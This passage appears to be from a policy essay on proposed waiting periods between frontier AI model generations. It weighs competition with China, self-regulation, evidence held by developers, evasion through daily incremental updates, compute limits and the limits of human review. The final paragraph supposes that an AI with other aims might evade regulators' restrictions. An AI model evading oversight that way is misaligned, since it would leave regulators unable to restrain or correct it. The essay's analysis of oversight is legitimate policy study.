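Anthropic's choice of the shorter period makes more sense as a response to competition. A company that waits alone is at a disadvantage because its rivals can use their best models at once. A law that covered every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage, but not the part that comes from competitors in other countries.

If the United States is nine months ahead of a country that doesn't wait, and each wait delays it by a full 60 days, the lead would be gone after four or five generations. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter controls on chips.

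Another objection is about who sets the pace. Responding to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The November proposals rely more on law. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than a federal bill in most areas and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

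Even so, developers hold most of the evidence that a regulator would need. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A waiting period that applied only after a company declared that it had reached such a threshold could start months late.

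Companies might also avoid a wait between generations by updating their AI a little every day, so that no single update clearly counts as a new model. Lorica likewise asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting computing power for research instead, and regulators could probably count chips more easily than generations. But the limits would have to be severe, since by Tadepalli's formula, halving the pace of software progress would require cutting experimental computing power by almost four fifths.

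Human reviewers could approve whatever they receive, as Cigna's doctors did when they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. That is less likely for frontier models, because a developer trains only a few a year and reviewers could spend weeks on each. But weeks may not be enough, which is the harder problem. METR's team worked for 77 days, well within the range of Amodei's waiting period, and still couldn't say whether Anthropic's progress had barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed.

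A rule can restrain an AI system only if the system or its owners obey it. Davidson thought that a safe, superhuman AI might honestly persuade regulators to drop their restrictions, for instance to let it cure diseases. An AI with other aims might evade them, and its impact could then grow faster than its capabilities had. Compulsory human review is therefore most useful while people can still refuse to approve a model and enforce that refusal.
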